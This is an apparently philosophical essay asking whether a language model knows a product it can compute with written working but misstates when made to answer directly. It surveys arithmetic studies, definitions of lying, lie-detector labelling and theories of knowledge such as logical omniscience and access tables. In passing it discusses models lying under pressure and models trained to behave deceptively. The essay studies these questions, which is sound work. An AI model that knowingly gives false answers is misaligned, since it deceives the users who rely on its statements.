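# Does a language model know an answer it could compute but has not yet computed?

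## The question, the terms and a worked case

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue text, and it answers a question one small piece at a time. Such a model often gets a question right after writing out some working but gets the same question wrong when it must answer at once. Researchers disagree about whether, in the second case, the model knows the answer and fails to give it or has no answer until it has done the work. This matters for research on honesty in AI systems, because a false answer may be a lie if the model knows better but is a mistake if it doesn't.

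In a constructed example, a user asks a model for 3,847 × 2,916. The model splits the second number into 2,000, 900, 10 and 6, writes down the four partial products (7,694,000; 3,462,300; 38,470; and 23,082) and adds them up to 11,217,852, which is correct. In a fresh conversation, the user asks for the same product and tells the model to reply with the number alone. It replies 11,214,852, which is wrong. Did the model know the product when it gave the second answer?

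The wrong answer is off by 3,000, or about 0.03%, and seven of its eight digits are right. Near misses are common when models multiply without writing out the steps. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplication problems to several small models that had to fill in the product directly. When one of these models, Qwen3.5-2B, was wrong, it missed by 1.1% on average.

The wrong digit is also in a typical place. In long multiplication, the units digit of this product depends only on 7 × 6, which is 42, so it is 2. The thousands digit depends on four such products, which add up to 76, and on a carry of 11 from the columns to the right, which takes six more products to work out. The total is 87, so the digit is 7. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model trained in the standard way on products of two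 four-digit numbers learned the outer digits early and never learned the four from the thousands to the millions. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports a similar pattern in two general-purpose models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which were most accurate at the two ends of a product and least accurate in the middle.

The leading digits are easier because rounding gives a close estimate of them (3,800 × 2,900 is 11.02 million). A model can therefore produce a number of the right size, with the right ending, without doing the full multiplication. Some models fail even on the ending. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), two Llama 2 models confidently gave the correct first digit of 592 × 392 but failed on the last, which requires only 2 × 2.

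### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens. A token is a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. To produce the next token, the model turns every token so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers, each of which recombines them. It then scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one, usually the highest-scoring or one of the highest. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and runs again on the longer text.

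The number of layers in a model limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence within a pass. Qwen2.5-72B, a model Yu (2024) studied in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, has 80 layers whether the question is easy or hard. A model can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results. Once the model in the illustration has written the partial product 7,694,000, every later pass can read it instead of computing it again.

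Written reasoning, also called chain of thought (CoT), consists of the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. A direct answer has no written reasoning before it. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 25 kinds of reasoning task in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. The model wrote an average of 197 tokens per question with reasoning and about one without.

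Many current models write out reasoning by default, sometimes where the user does not see it, and some can call a calculator, so an answer that looks immediate may follow pages of working. To get a direct answer, an experimenter has to switch these aids off or forbid them. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told models to answer immediately with "just the number". Where the software allowed it, he also began the model's response with "Answer:", so that the model had to give the answer next.

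Researchers, including Greenblatt, often say loosely that a model computes a direct answer in a single forward pass. Strictly, this is true only of the first token. Bolton and colleagues note that models in the Llama 3 family pack up to three digits into a token, while Qwen models use one token per digit. Written without commas, 11217852 therefore takes three passes in a Llama 3 model and eight in a Qwen model. In the illustration, a Llama-style model would go wrong at its second token, with 148 in place of 178, and a Qwen-style model at its fifth. In each later pass, the model runs through its layers again and can read the digits it has already written, but it has no written partial products to read. "When it gave the second answer" therefore refers to a short stretch of time, and what the model has worked out may change between the first digit and the last.

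### Lies, mistakes and the labels that separate them

Research on language models often defines lying as stating what one believes to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a version of this definition in which the statement must be false and the model must believe it is false. *Telling FIBS* (2026) aims to detect "knowing falsehoods", which it defines in much the same way, and it explicitly leaves intent to deceive out of the definition.

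Other definitions also require an intent to deceive. Pepp, in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems*, quotes a standard philosophical analysis with three conditions: the speaker says something to a hearer, believes it false, and intends the hearer to believe it because the speaker said it. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) applies the third condition to AI, defining a model's deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* reports that no definition of lying is universally accepted, and *Lying and Deception* reports that several philosophers have recently argued that a lie needs no intent to deceive.

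All of these definitions require the speaker to believe that the statement is false, and it is unclear whether the model in the illustration did. If it had already computed 11,217,852 when it wrote 11,214,852, it presumably believed that the number it wrote was wrong. If 11,214,852 was the best answer it had, it did not believe this, and so it did not lie under either the narrower or the wider definitions.

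Researchers have to decide such cases before an experiment. They give each of the model's statements a ground-truth label (lie, mistake or honest), then score a lie detector or a measure of honesty against those labels. Cooney and colleagues built one of their test sets from trivia questions. They first asked the model each question under a neutral prompt and kept only those it answered correctly, which they took as evidence that the model believed the correct answer. They then asked the same questions under prompts that induce lying, such as pressure, role-play or a plain instruction to lie.

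Answering a trivia question mostly requires recalling a stored fact. A model that can recall the fact under one prompt can probably recall it under the other, so its neutral answer is reasonable evidence of what it believed when it gave the false one. The procedure works less well for 3,847 × 2,916. Under the neutral prompt, the model writes out its partial products and gets the right answer, so the question stays in the set. If the second prompt then requires only a number, the model incorrectly answers 11,214,852, and a researcher following the procedure records a lie. But the evidence that the model believed the right answer comes from a calculation it did under the first prompt and perhaps not under the second.

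Errors like this affect every score based on the labels. Suppose a researcher marks 100 false answers as lies when 40 of them are mistakes. A perfect detector would flag only the other 60, and the researcher would record that it had missed 40 lies. Cooney and colleagues grant that some of their own labels may be wrong and that a perfect detector might therefore score less than perfectly. They also surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

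Despite this difficulty, researchers are drawn to questions with computable answers for good reasons. Anyone can check a product, whereas Cooney and colleagues had to remove wrong and ambiguous answers from their trivia questions before using them. A short program can generate as many problems as an experiment needs and make them harder by adding digits. Memorization is less of a concern, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and a model is unlikely to have seen the products of more than a few. Luck is less of a concern too, because a blind guess at an eight-digit number is almost never right, while a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Bolton and colleagues call arithmetic an "easy, verifiable, controlled task" for this sort of work. Checking the arithmetic establishes the correct answer, but it can't show whether the model has that answer.

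### Three groups of questions

A given model answers some questions correctly without written reasoning. It answers others correctly only with written reasoning, and these are its reasoning-only items. It does not answer the rest correctly either way.

Published accuracy figures give a rough idea of how many questions are reasoning-only. If a model gets 90% of a set right with reasoning and 45% directly, at least 45% of the set is reasoning-only. The share is higher if reasoning made the model miss some questions it got right directly. The last column of the table gives the difference between the two accuracies.

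| Model and questions | Correct directly | Correct with reasoning | Reasoning-only, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 907 mostly easy competition maths problems (Greenblatt) | 45.2% | 90.6% | 45.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths word problems (Mehrafarin and Konstas) | 9% | 85% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multistep arithmetic (Mehrafarin and Konstas) | 0% | 66% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plausibility of sentences about sport (Mehrafarin and Konstas) | 74% | 79% | 5% |
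| Llama 3.1 8B, film recommendations (Mehrafarin and Konstas) | 63% | 53% | 0% |

The third row gives 65% because Mehrafarin and Konstas subtracted before rounding. The reasoning-only group is large in mathematics and can be small elsewhere. On film recommendations the model did worse with reasoning than without it, so the first group there must include some questions that the model gets wrong when it reasons.

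Which group a question belongs to depends on the model and on how the question is asked. Yu gave three Qwen2.5 models short chains of sums, in which each line adds to or subtracts from the result of the line before. All three were right nearly every time when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer directly, only the largest, with 72 billion parameters, got more than half of the five-step chains right. A five-step chain is often a first-group question for that model and usually a reasoning-only question for the two smaller ones.

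"Never" also needs a limit on reasoning. Greenblatt allowed Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per problem, and with more tokens the model might have solved some of the problems it missed. Chance also makes the categories harder to separate, because a model that picks its tokens partly at random may get a hard product right on one attempt in ten.

If a model gives the right product whenever it is asked for an immediate answer, but a wrong one after an instruction to mislead, almost everyone will agree that it had the right one available. If it cannot reach the right product by any available method, its wrong answer is a mistake on any account. The dispute concerns the reasoning-only items. On the capacity view, a model knows whatever it can work out from what it has within some limit of effort, so the model in the illustration knew the product both times. On the access view,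 a model knows only what is available to it under the conditions in which it answers, so the model in the illustration may not have known that the product was 11,217,852 when it had to reply with the number alone.

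## The view that a model knows what it can work out

Most of the capacity view's appeal comes from easy cases. Hardly anyone has considered whether 83,190 is composite (has factors besides itself and 1), yet most people can answer as soon as they notice the final 0. It sounds wrong to say that they didn't know it until they were asked. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses this number to show how hard it is to separate what people know from what they would know if asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) has a similar case. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than 9, fewer than 10 and so on, but she can't have stored a separate belief for every number. One common answer, which the entry credits to Daniel Dennett, is that she believes these things implicitly because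 she could quickly derive them from something she has stored.

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, take a similar view of knowledge. A normal adult has known that 7 + 5 = 12 since early childhood, even while asleep, and knows many truths of basic arithmetic that she has never considered. On their account, knowing something requires having the information "available to mind" but doesn't require thinking about it.

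A capacity theorist extends this to calculation. A person asked whether she knows what 25 × 12 is can honestly say yes and then take two seconds to arrive at 300. When she said yes, she had a method she could trust. A model that can write out four partial products and add them up has the same sort of method for 3,847 × 2,916, and it needs no new information from outside to apply it. The theorist sees no reason why a paragraph of work should stop the model from knowing its product if two seconds of work don't stop the person from knowing hers. Cooney and colleagues' labelling procedure relies on something like this view when a question needs working out, since it counts a belief that the model showed under a different prompt.

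### Knowledge with no limit on effort

The trouble is that effort comes in degrees, and a theory of knowledge that ignores it altogether produces agents who know far too much. The standard example is epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, in the form that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave it. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, explains the idea with the weather. Someone who hasn't looked outside can't rule out a scenario in which it is raining or one in which it isn't. When she sees the rain, she drops the dry scenario. To know something is for it to hold in every scenario that one can't rule out. In symbols, with Kφ for "the agent knows that φ":

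Kφ is true in scenario s if and only if φ is true in every scenario s′ that the agent cannot rule out from s.

In the usual versions of this logic, the scenarios themselves obey the laws of logic, and a closure principle follows:

If Kφ₁, …, Kφₙ are true, and φ₁, …, φₙ together entail ψ, then Kψ is true.

The proof starts from the premises φ₁ to φₙ, which hold in every scenario the agent can't rule out. Wherever they all hold, ψ holds too. So ψ holds in every scenario the agent can't rule out, which is what it means to know ψ.

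Under unlimited closure, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. An agent who knows the axioms of arithmetic would therefore know that 3,847 × 2,916 = 11,217,852. It would also know the prime factors of every number and every theorem that anyone will ever prove from those axioms. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and nobody thinks real agents have it. Aaronson points out that a person can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. Jago adds that mathematicians learned something from the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although the theorem followed from what they already accepted. If unlimited closure held for language models, a model that knew the axioms would know the right answer to every arithmetic problem it got wrong, so it could never make an honest mistake in arithmetic.

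Hintikka saw the problem and at first kept the principle, arguing that his logic described an idealised kind of knowledge. If someone claims to know the premises and would accept an argument from them to the conclusion, it is indefensible for him to keep denying that he knows the conclusion. Jago replies that some of these arguments are too long for anyone to follow. If we drop the requirement that the person would accept the argument, calling his denial "indefensible" means only that a proof exists, which is no reason to think he knows the conclusion.

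In 1975 Hintikka proposed instead to limit what an agent must know by the depth of a sentence, meaning how many quantifiers (expressions such as "every" and "some") are nested inside one another. This doesn't help much with multiplication, because in ordinary notation neither 7 × 6 = 42 nor the eight-digit product contains any quantifiers, though the eight-digit product takes much more work.

### Knowledge as what an agent can compute efficiently

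Aaronson looks for the limit in computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. His clearest case concerns prime numbers. When he wrote, the largest known prime, p, was 2^43112609 − 1, which has nearly 13 million digits. Exactly one number, p′, is the next prime after p. A theorem guarantees a prime between any whole number above 1 and its double, so a program that tests the numbers after p one by one is certain to find p′. Yet nobody would have accepted p′ as a known prime, or awarded a record to someone for describing it as the next prime after p.

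The best explanation Aaronson can suggest is that there is a fast method for writing out the digits of p but no method for p′ that anyone can prove to be fast. A method is "fast" here if its number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of digits n, such as n². School multiplication is fast because multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit products, which is 16 for four-digit numbers and a million for thousand-digit numbers. No fast method is known for factoring. Aaronson puts the best known method at roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, which eventually outgrows every polynomial.

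This suggests a limited capacity view, on which an agent knows the answers that it has an efficient method for finding. Aaronson connects this view with everyday questions such as "Do you know Spanish?", which are about whether someone can handle a large family of tasks in a reasonable time. Know-how limited in this way can also be closed under sensible rules without the agent becoming omniscient. In 1965 the computer scientist Alan Cobham wrote down axioms for efficient computation. They start from simple functions such as addition and multiplication and allow an agent to combine them, for instance by feeding the output of one into another, or to repeat them a limited number of times. These axioms generate exactly the functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time.

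The limit is not an arbitrary boundary between kinds of problem. It stays in the same place under nearly all changes to the details of the computer, and logicians have arrived at the same class of functions in several different ways. But it separates families of questions by how the work grows, and the dispute about language models is over single questions. Aaronson raises this difficulty using chess. Perfect play on an ordinary board might take about 10^60 steps, but that number is fixed, so nothing in Cobham's axioms explains why a person who knows the rules doesn't know how to play perfectly. He answers that growth rates usually do explain which problems are hard in practice. Even if that is so, they don't settle whether a model knows the answer to 3,847 × 2,916 before computing it.

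The limit also allows very long computations. Multiplying two numbers of a million digits each by the school method takes a trillion single-digit products. At one a second, this would take a person more than 30,000 years, yet by this criterion she already knows the answer. Aaronson notes that if someone proved a conjecture about the gaps between primes, p′ would become a known prime by his criterion, even though nobody had worked out any of its digits. He concludes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of omniscience, except in the limiting case where questions grow without bound.

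Under the efficiency criterion, the model in the illustration knows the product in both conversations, provided that its method is reliable. It has an efficient way to multiply whether or not it may write anything down.

### Knowledge within n steps

A stricter approach counts the steps of reasoning between what an agent already has and the conclusion. Bjerring and Skipper's *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* (2019) takes this approach. Bjerring and Tang's *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (2023) cites it among several attempts to describe agents who can deduce competently but are not omniscient.

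Let K₀ be what an agent knows outright. K₁ adds everything that follows from K₀ by one application of a basic rule, K₂ adds everything that follows from K₁ by one more, and so on. On an n-step version of the capacity view, the agent knows whatever is in Kₙ. Setting n to 0 gives the agent no credit for what it could work out, while removing the limit on n makes it omniscient again.

Anyone who sets a cap in between has to accept the awkward result that an agent can know something and fail to know an obvious, immediate consequence of it. If the agent always knew what followed by one obvious step from its knowledge, it would also know what followed by two steps, or three, or any number, and would be omniscient. Bjerring and Tang similarly point out that a chain of obvious steps eventually reaches a conclusion that is not obvious from the starting point, so there must be a step at which the conclusions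 stop being obvious from there.

The count also depends on what a step is. If multiplying by a round number is one step and adding two numbers is another, the model's working for 3,847 × 2,916 takes seven steps after splitting up 2,916. If each single-digit product is a step, the same calculation takes 16 before any adding or carrying. With n set at 10, the model knows the product only if steps are counted the first way.

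A more serious problem is that a short derivation may be very hard to find. Aaronson discusses a 1956 letter in which the logician Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could determine whether a statement has a proof of n symbols or fewer. Trying every string of symbols would work, but with n at 1,000 the search would take far longer than the universe will last. An agent can be a few steps away from a conclusion and have no idea which steps to take. If the view limits only the length of the derivation, it implies that this agent already knows the conclusion.

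For a language model, n can be a number of tokens. A researcher can cap the number of tokens the model writes before answering, and count an answer as known within b tokens if the model reliably gets it right under a cap of b. If b is 0, only answers that the model can give directly count as known. The four partial products and their sum fit in a short paragraph, so the product in the illustration would count as known under all but the smallest caps.

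Counting tokens is only a rough way to count steps of inference, because a model does some calculation in every forward pass and can also write tokens that make no progress. In logic Kₙ can only grow as n increases, but written reasoning can make a model miss questions it would have got right by answering directly, as with the film recommendations. Errors also accumulate over long calculations. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes an eight-step calculation correctly 92% of the time and a hundred-step one only 37% of the time. The capacity theorist therefore has to specify a minimum reliability as well as a maximum length.

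The capacity view depends on which budget counts. The budget the model actually had when it answered is the least arbitrary choice, but choosing it gives up the view, since a model told to reply with the number alone had a budget of zero. Choosing the largest budget the software permits keeps the view but makes knowledge depend on a setting. A company that doubled the maximum would add to what its model knew without changing the model. A capacity theorist can fairly answer that many useful words have vague limits, and that every reasonable limit covers a multiplication that takes one paragraph of work. This is a good answer for easy reasoning-only items, but it helps much less with a competition problem that takes a model 10,000 tokens.

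### Holding a belief and being ready to form one

Robert Audi objects in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) that the capacity theorist mistakes a disposition to believe for a dispositional belief. A dispositional belief is one that a person already holds but isn't thinking about, such as a date she has memorised. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief that she doesn't yet hold.

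Byerly (2012), in *Faith as an Epistemic Disposition*, borrows from Audi the idea that a disposition has conditions that set it off and a characteristic result. For a fragile glass, these are pressure and breaking. In one of Byerly's examples, he is disposed to believe that he is seeing a black cat whenever he has the visual experience of one. Presumably he still has this disposition in a room with no cat, where he doesn't believe he is seeing one. He is also disposed to believe q whenever he believes p and believes that if p then q. In the illustration, the model has only a disposition to believe that the product is 11,217,852 until working through the partial products sets off the disposition and produces the belief.

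A capacity theorist can reply that multiplying, unlike seeing a cat, brings in no new information. But proving Fermat's Last Theorem brings in no new information either, so the reply works only if the theorist also limits how much effort working out an answer can take.

A capacity theorist could better reply that the instruction to give the number alone masks the model's knowledge. Rose and Schaffer describe similar masking in the case of Kate, who has memorised the year Queen Elizabeth died. In her history exam she panics, her mind goes blank and she writes 1603, feeling that she is guessing. Rose and Schaffer hold that she believed the date was 1603 all along and that panic masked her belief, much as careful packing stops a fragile glass from breaking when something hits it.

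The comparison is weaker than it looks. Rose and Schaffer rely on Kate's "guess" being right because the date is in her memory. The model's direct answer is wrong, and its success with written reasoning doesn't show that it had the product stored. Packing also leaves the glass as fragile as before, whereas forbidding written work removes the process that would have produced the number. A closer comparison is molten glass, which won't be fragile until it cools, so the heat isn't masking any fragility. The reply would be much stronger if the model had already computed the product internally but failed to write it.

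Audi's distinction also has a drawback. Applied strictly, it may imply that nobody believed that 83,190 was composite until the question came up. But the dispositions that philosophers associate with belief can separate this case from the long multiplication. These include surprise at contrary evidence and reliance on a claim in making plans, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who hears that 83,190 is prime will object almost at once, but someone who hasn't multiplied 3,847 by 2,916 will probably pay an invoice that wrongly gives the product as 11,214,852. A capacity theorist could limit knowledge to what an agent can derive quickly, but that would exclude many reasoning-only items.

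Someone may also know something without believing it. Rose and Schaffer report a survey by Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel in which most people said that characters like Kate knew the answer, but only a minority said that they believed it. When Rose and Schaffer reworded the questions to bring out the dispositional sense of belief, the result reversed. If the original result is right, a capacity theorist could show that a model knew the product without showing that it believed its own answer to be false, and the definitions of lying require that belief.

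### Checking 43 × 37 and factoring 1,591

A person who remembers some algebra can answer "Is 43 × 37 equal to 1,591?" in her head, because (40 + 3)(40 − 3) is 1,600 − 9. She would need longer to answer "What are the prime factors of 1,591?", because if she tries the primes in order, eleven will fail before she reaches 37. But the two answers state the same fact, since 43 and 37 are both prime. Robert Stalnaker, whom Aaronson quotes, asks whether someone who can do the check but can't find the factors knows what the factors are. He adds that the two answers have the same content even if one distinguishes contents very finely.

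The example is a problem for every version of the capacity view that counts a fact as known if it can be reached within a set limit on effort, because the same fact can be easy to reach from one question and hard to reach from another. Counting steps doesn't solve this. The derivation of 43 × 37 = 1,591 is short, and one more step gives the factors of 1,591, so on the n-step view a person knows the factors even if she can't name them when asked.

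Aaronson suggests asking about kinds of question instead of single facts, so that knowing an answer means knowing how to answer questions of that kind. A person can have a fast method for multiplying without having one for factoring. But every question belongs to many kinds. Whether 432,150 is composite belongs to a hard family, which asks this about any large number, and to a trivial one, which asks it about numbers ending in 0. Aaronson concludes that an agent must have a fast method for some family and must also recognise that the question belongs to it. For example, someone who notices that 1,591 is 9 less than 1,600 can write it as 40² − 3² and immediately find its factors. Whether she can name them may depend on what she notices when asked. Elga and Rayo include this dependence in their account of knowledge by using access tables, which list the information an agent has for each task.

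A model might be able to tell that its answer, 11,214,852, was wrong without knowing the right one. The digits of 2,916 add up to 18, so it and all its multiples are divisible by 9. The digits of 11,214,852 add up to 24, so that number isn't divisible by 9 and can't be the product. A model could work this out in a line or two without doing the multiplication. A lie requires only that the speaker believe the statement false, so a capacity theorist who wants to call the direct answer a lie doesn't have to show that the model knew the product.

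## The view that knowledge depends on what is available when the question is answered

A person can confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591 and still be unable to name the factors of 1,591. The access view holds that what she knows depends on what she can use to answer the question she is asked. The view has a strict version and a wider one.

On the strict version of this view, a model knows an answer only if its activations, the lists of numbers that pass through its layers, represent that answer when it responds. The model in the illustration wrote 11,214,852, so it knew the correct product, 11,217,852, only if its activations represented that number in some form while it was writing.

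The wider version comes from Stalnaker and from Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, who developed his idea. It concerns what information an agent can use in a given situation, whether she has it stored or quickly produces it. Stalnaker held that an agent has access to information when she can make her actions depend on it, a definition that *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* adapts. He also thought that a person can have several states of belief at once, each guiding her in different situations.

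### Phone books, neighbours and "dreamt"

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, begin with the telephone directories of the early 1980s. An ordinary directory lists people by name, and a reverse directory lists the same entries by number. Hackers prized reverse directories because a hacker who had only a number could look up the name, call, and use the name to win the person's trust. With an ordinary directory, he would have had to search hundreds of pages. Both books contain the same information, but only the reverse directory makes it easy to get from a number to a name.

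Human memory can work in one direction too. In another of their examples, Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, whom he rarely sees. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she's the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he says that he knows but can't come up with the name. To predict what Jack will do, we have to say what information he has available for which question. If we say only whether he believes that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, we would expect him to be able to answer both questions or neither.

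Drawing on Audi's distinction, one could reply that Jack has no belief about his neighbour until a question prompts one. Elga and Rayo ask what about Jack, before the question, explains why he answers so quickly when he hears her name. If a memory explains it, we still have to say which questions bring that memory back, so the dependence on conditions remains.

Elga and Rayo's third example is the puzzle of whether any English word ends in "mt". Many people need a while to think of "dreamt", although they already knew the word and its spelling. If someone had told them beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they might have thought, "I knew that already." Elga and Rayo conclude that the solver had the information all along and that solving the puzzle makes it available for a new purpose.

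This last conclusion doesn't easily apply to long multiplication. Someone who hears that 3,847 × 2,916 is 11,217,852 won't think she already knew it, however good she is at multiplying. She has a method for finding the product, whereas the person with the puzzle has the spelling of "dreamt" in memory but can't retrieve it from the last two letters. The puzzle shows that an agent can have information and be unable to use it for some purpose, but it gives no reason to think the model had its product all along.

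The reply about Jack is also more convincing when applied to the model. The model already had a method of multiplying, which is a good explanation of its later success, so we don't have to credit it with a memory of the product.

### Access tables

Elga and Rayo represent an agent's information with an access table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition with the information available to the agent in that condition. An elicitation condition is a situation where the agent must choose what to do, such as being asked who lives in apartment 23-H. In Jack's table, the row for that question contains nothing relevant, but the row for being asked where Beatrice Ogden lives contains the information that she lives in 23-H. The information in a row can be false.

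Elicitation conditions can differ in how the agent has to respond as well as in what the agent is asked. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with visual agnosia, a disorder of visual recognition, who looks at a diagonal slot. She can't describe its angle or hold up a card at the same angle, but she turns the card correctly when she puts it through the slot. Sometimes people need to perform an action to retrieve the information. Many can't say whether they loop the lace around their right thumb when they tie their shoes unless they tie one or imagine doing it.

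Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn access tables into a theory of rational choice. They give each condition c a probability function P_c and propose the following rule:

In condition c, choose the action with the highest expected utility according to P_c.

In Elga and Rayo's main example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson notices that Moriarty has left the answer on a note. He should obviously look at it. But standard decision theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so on that theory Watson is already certain of the answer and gains nothing by looking. On Elga and Rayo's theory, Watson's probabilities in this condition can leave him uncertain of the solution, which makes it rational to look.

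Elga and Rayo do not discuss language models, but a table for the multiplication could have three rows. Suppose that, without writing, the model can't find the exact product but can test whether 11,214,852 is divisible by 9, and so reject that number at once.

| Elicitation condition | Information available in that condition |
|---|---|
| Give the product at once | The product is about 11.2 million and ends in 2 |
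| Say at once whether the product is 11,214,852 | The product is not 11,214,852 |
| Reason in writing, then give the product | The product is 11,217,852 |

A user who receives the direct answer 11,214,852 might ask, "Is that right?" With this table, the model correctly answers no. On the wider access view, this doesn't show that the model knew the number was wrong when it wrote it, because the user's second question created a new elicitation condition. The model may have been able to use the test of nines on a number already written but not while it was producing one.

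The row for written reasoning needs a qualification, because Elga and Rayo use "accessible" to mean immediately available. A hacker who has to search an ordinary directory page by page doesn't have immediate access to the name, and a model that has just started to write out partial products doesn't have immediate access to their sum. In the 2021 paper, a thinker's attention shifts as she reasons, and new batches of obvious logical information become available to her. Strictly, then, written reasoning takes the model through a series of conditions, and the product becomes available only near the end. If so, a correct answer after a page of working is evidence that the working made the product available, not that it was available before the model started.

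### Does the answer have to be there already?

The strict version makes knowledge depend on something a researcher could in principle look for inside the model. But it also needs a rule for when the answer has to be there. Before a model reads a question, its activations contain nothing about that question. The model does have its weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how each layer recombines its input. It gets from "the capital of Australia" to "Canberra" by running the question through those layers, so even recalling a capital city is a computation. If the answer had to be in the activations before the question arrived, no model would know any capital city.

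A strict theorist could count an answer as known if it forms during the forward pass, as long as it is available by the time the model responds. She then can't deny that a model knows an answer merely because the model had to compute it. On this view, a model that works out 25 × 12 within its layers knows that the product is 300.

She could instead require the weights to store the answer. They presumably store some association between Australia and Canberra, and they can't store many of the 81 million products of two four-digit numbers. But this requirement separates cases that may be alike in every way that matters to a user. One program could look up 7 × 6 in a table and another could add 7 six times, and both would give 42 in a fraction of a second.

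Elga and Rayo make the same point with a comparison from Parikh's *Sentences, Belief and Logical Omniscience, or What Does Deduction Tell Us?* (2008). Some people who order a book care only that it ships quickly, not whether the seller takes it from a warehouse or prints it on demand. Likewise, a theorist explaining an agent's behaviour may care only whether the agent can use a piece of information quickly, not whether the agent had already represented it.

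I think this is a good reason not to require storage, but it doesn't settle every case. Suppose a model has to give a wrong answer to 25 × 12 and writes 7 without working out 300. On the wider version, the model knew the product was 300 because it could have used that answer at once, but on the strict version it didn't know, because it never computed the answer.

 

A researcher who is studying lies may care about this difference even if someone who only wants correct products doesn't.

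A plausible strict version of this view also has to require that the answer be represented in a way that can affect the model's response, because a system can contain information it can't use. Stalnaker describes a simple machine that takes two whole numbers and has a separate component to register whether each is odd or even. In one version, a third component combines these results, and the machine reports only whether the sum is odd or even. Two even numbers produce the same report as two odd ones. As *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* points out, the first component has the information that its number is even, but nothing the whole machine does can depend on it. By the same reasoning, finding 11,217,852 in a model's middle layers wouldn't establish that the model could use it.

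Long answers raise a further problem, because a model that writes the product 11217852 one digit at a time might work out each digit only when it needs it. If the strict theorist requires the whole number to be present before the first digit is written, she may have to say that a model doesn't know products it always gets right. She could more reasonably ask whether the model knows each digit when it writes it, but then the model may know the start of an answer before it knows the rest.

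### How finely to divide conditions

The wider version avoids these questions about storage, but someone has to decide which situations count as the same elicitation condition. Suppose a model gets a product right when the user types the factors with commas and wrong when the user leaves the commas out. A table with a row for every way of typing a question would fit all the model's responses but be little more than a list of them. If all requests for a product shared a single row, it would combine direct answers with answers after written reasoning, and no one entry would fit both.

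Elga and Rayo propose that the conditions be fine enough to account for as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description of it. The rows don't have to correspond to parts of the agent's mind. They want to be able to say that two creatures with very different internal workings have the same information available.

They leave open whether each agent has one correct table or whether tables are just models that theorists should judge by their usefulness. If tables are only useful models, two researchers could divide the conditions differently and disagree about whether an AI system knew something, without either being mistaken. This is less of a worry for the division between answering at once and reasoning in writing, because a model that reasons in writing can do much more computation before it answers.

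### Whether a table explains anything

Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, worries that a table pairing situations with information might be just a complicated redescription of what the agent is disposed to do. Some such pairing always matches the agent's behaviour. Even more pairings match if the theorist can also vary what the agent wants, and Egan asks what extra constraints would rule some of them out.

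This matters for deciding whether the model is lying. Its direct answer of 11,214,852 fits both a table on which it lacks the exact product and is trying to be accurate, and one on which it has the product and is trying to mislead. We can't tell from the wrong answer alone which table is right. If the model gets similar products wrong whenever it has to answer at once, even when it has no apparent reason to mislead anyone, the first table becomes more likely. Evidence from inside the model could also help us choose between them.

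Elga and Rayo can reply that tables predict some behavior that ordinary descriptions of belief can't. They imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness does the reverse. Both are confused about the beard, but knowing this doesn't let us predict which of them will help the artist draw one, while a table does.

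This shows that a description of the witnesses has to mention conditions, but not why each witness has different information in different conditions. Elga and Rayo deliberately leave that mechanism open. A table drawn up from one set of responses is most informative when it predicts others. For example, the row for direct answers predicts that the model will also get the thousands digit wrong when it has to fill in an invoice total immediately. If the model gets that digit right, the row was wrong or too broad.

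### Bjerring and Tang's objection

The most developed objection concerns the information in a single row. Elga and Rayo favour describing that information by which possible worlds the agent treats as likely. Arithmetical truths hold in every possible world, so every row seems to contain the product. Stalnaker answers that people in such cases lack information about symbols. Someone may not know that "3,847 × 2,916" and "11,217,852" stand for the same number, and this depends on how people use the symbols, so it isn't true in every possible world.

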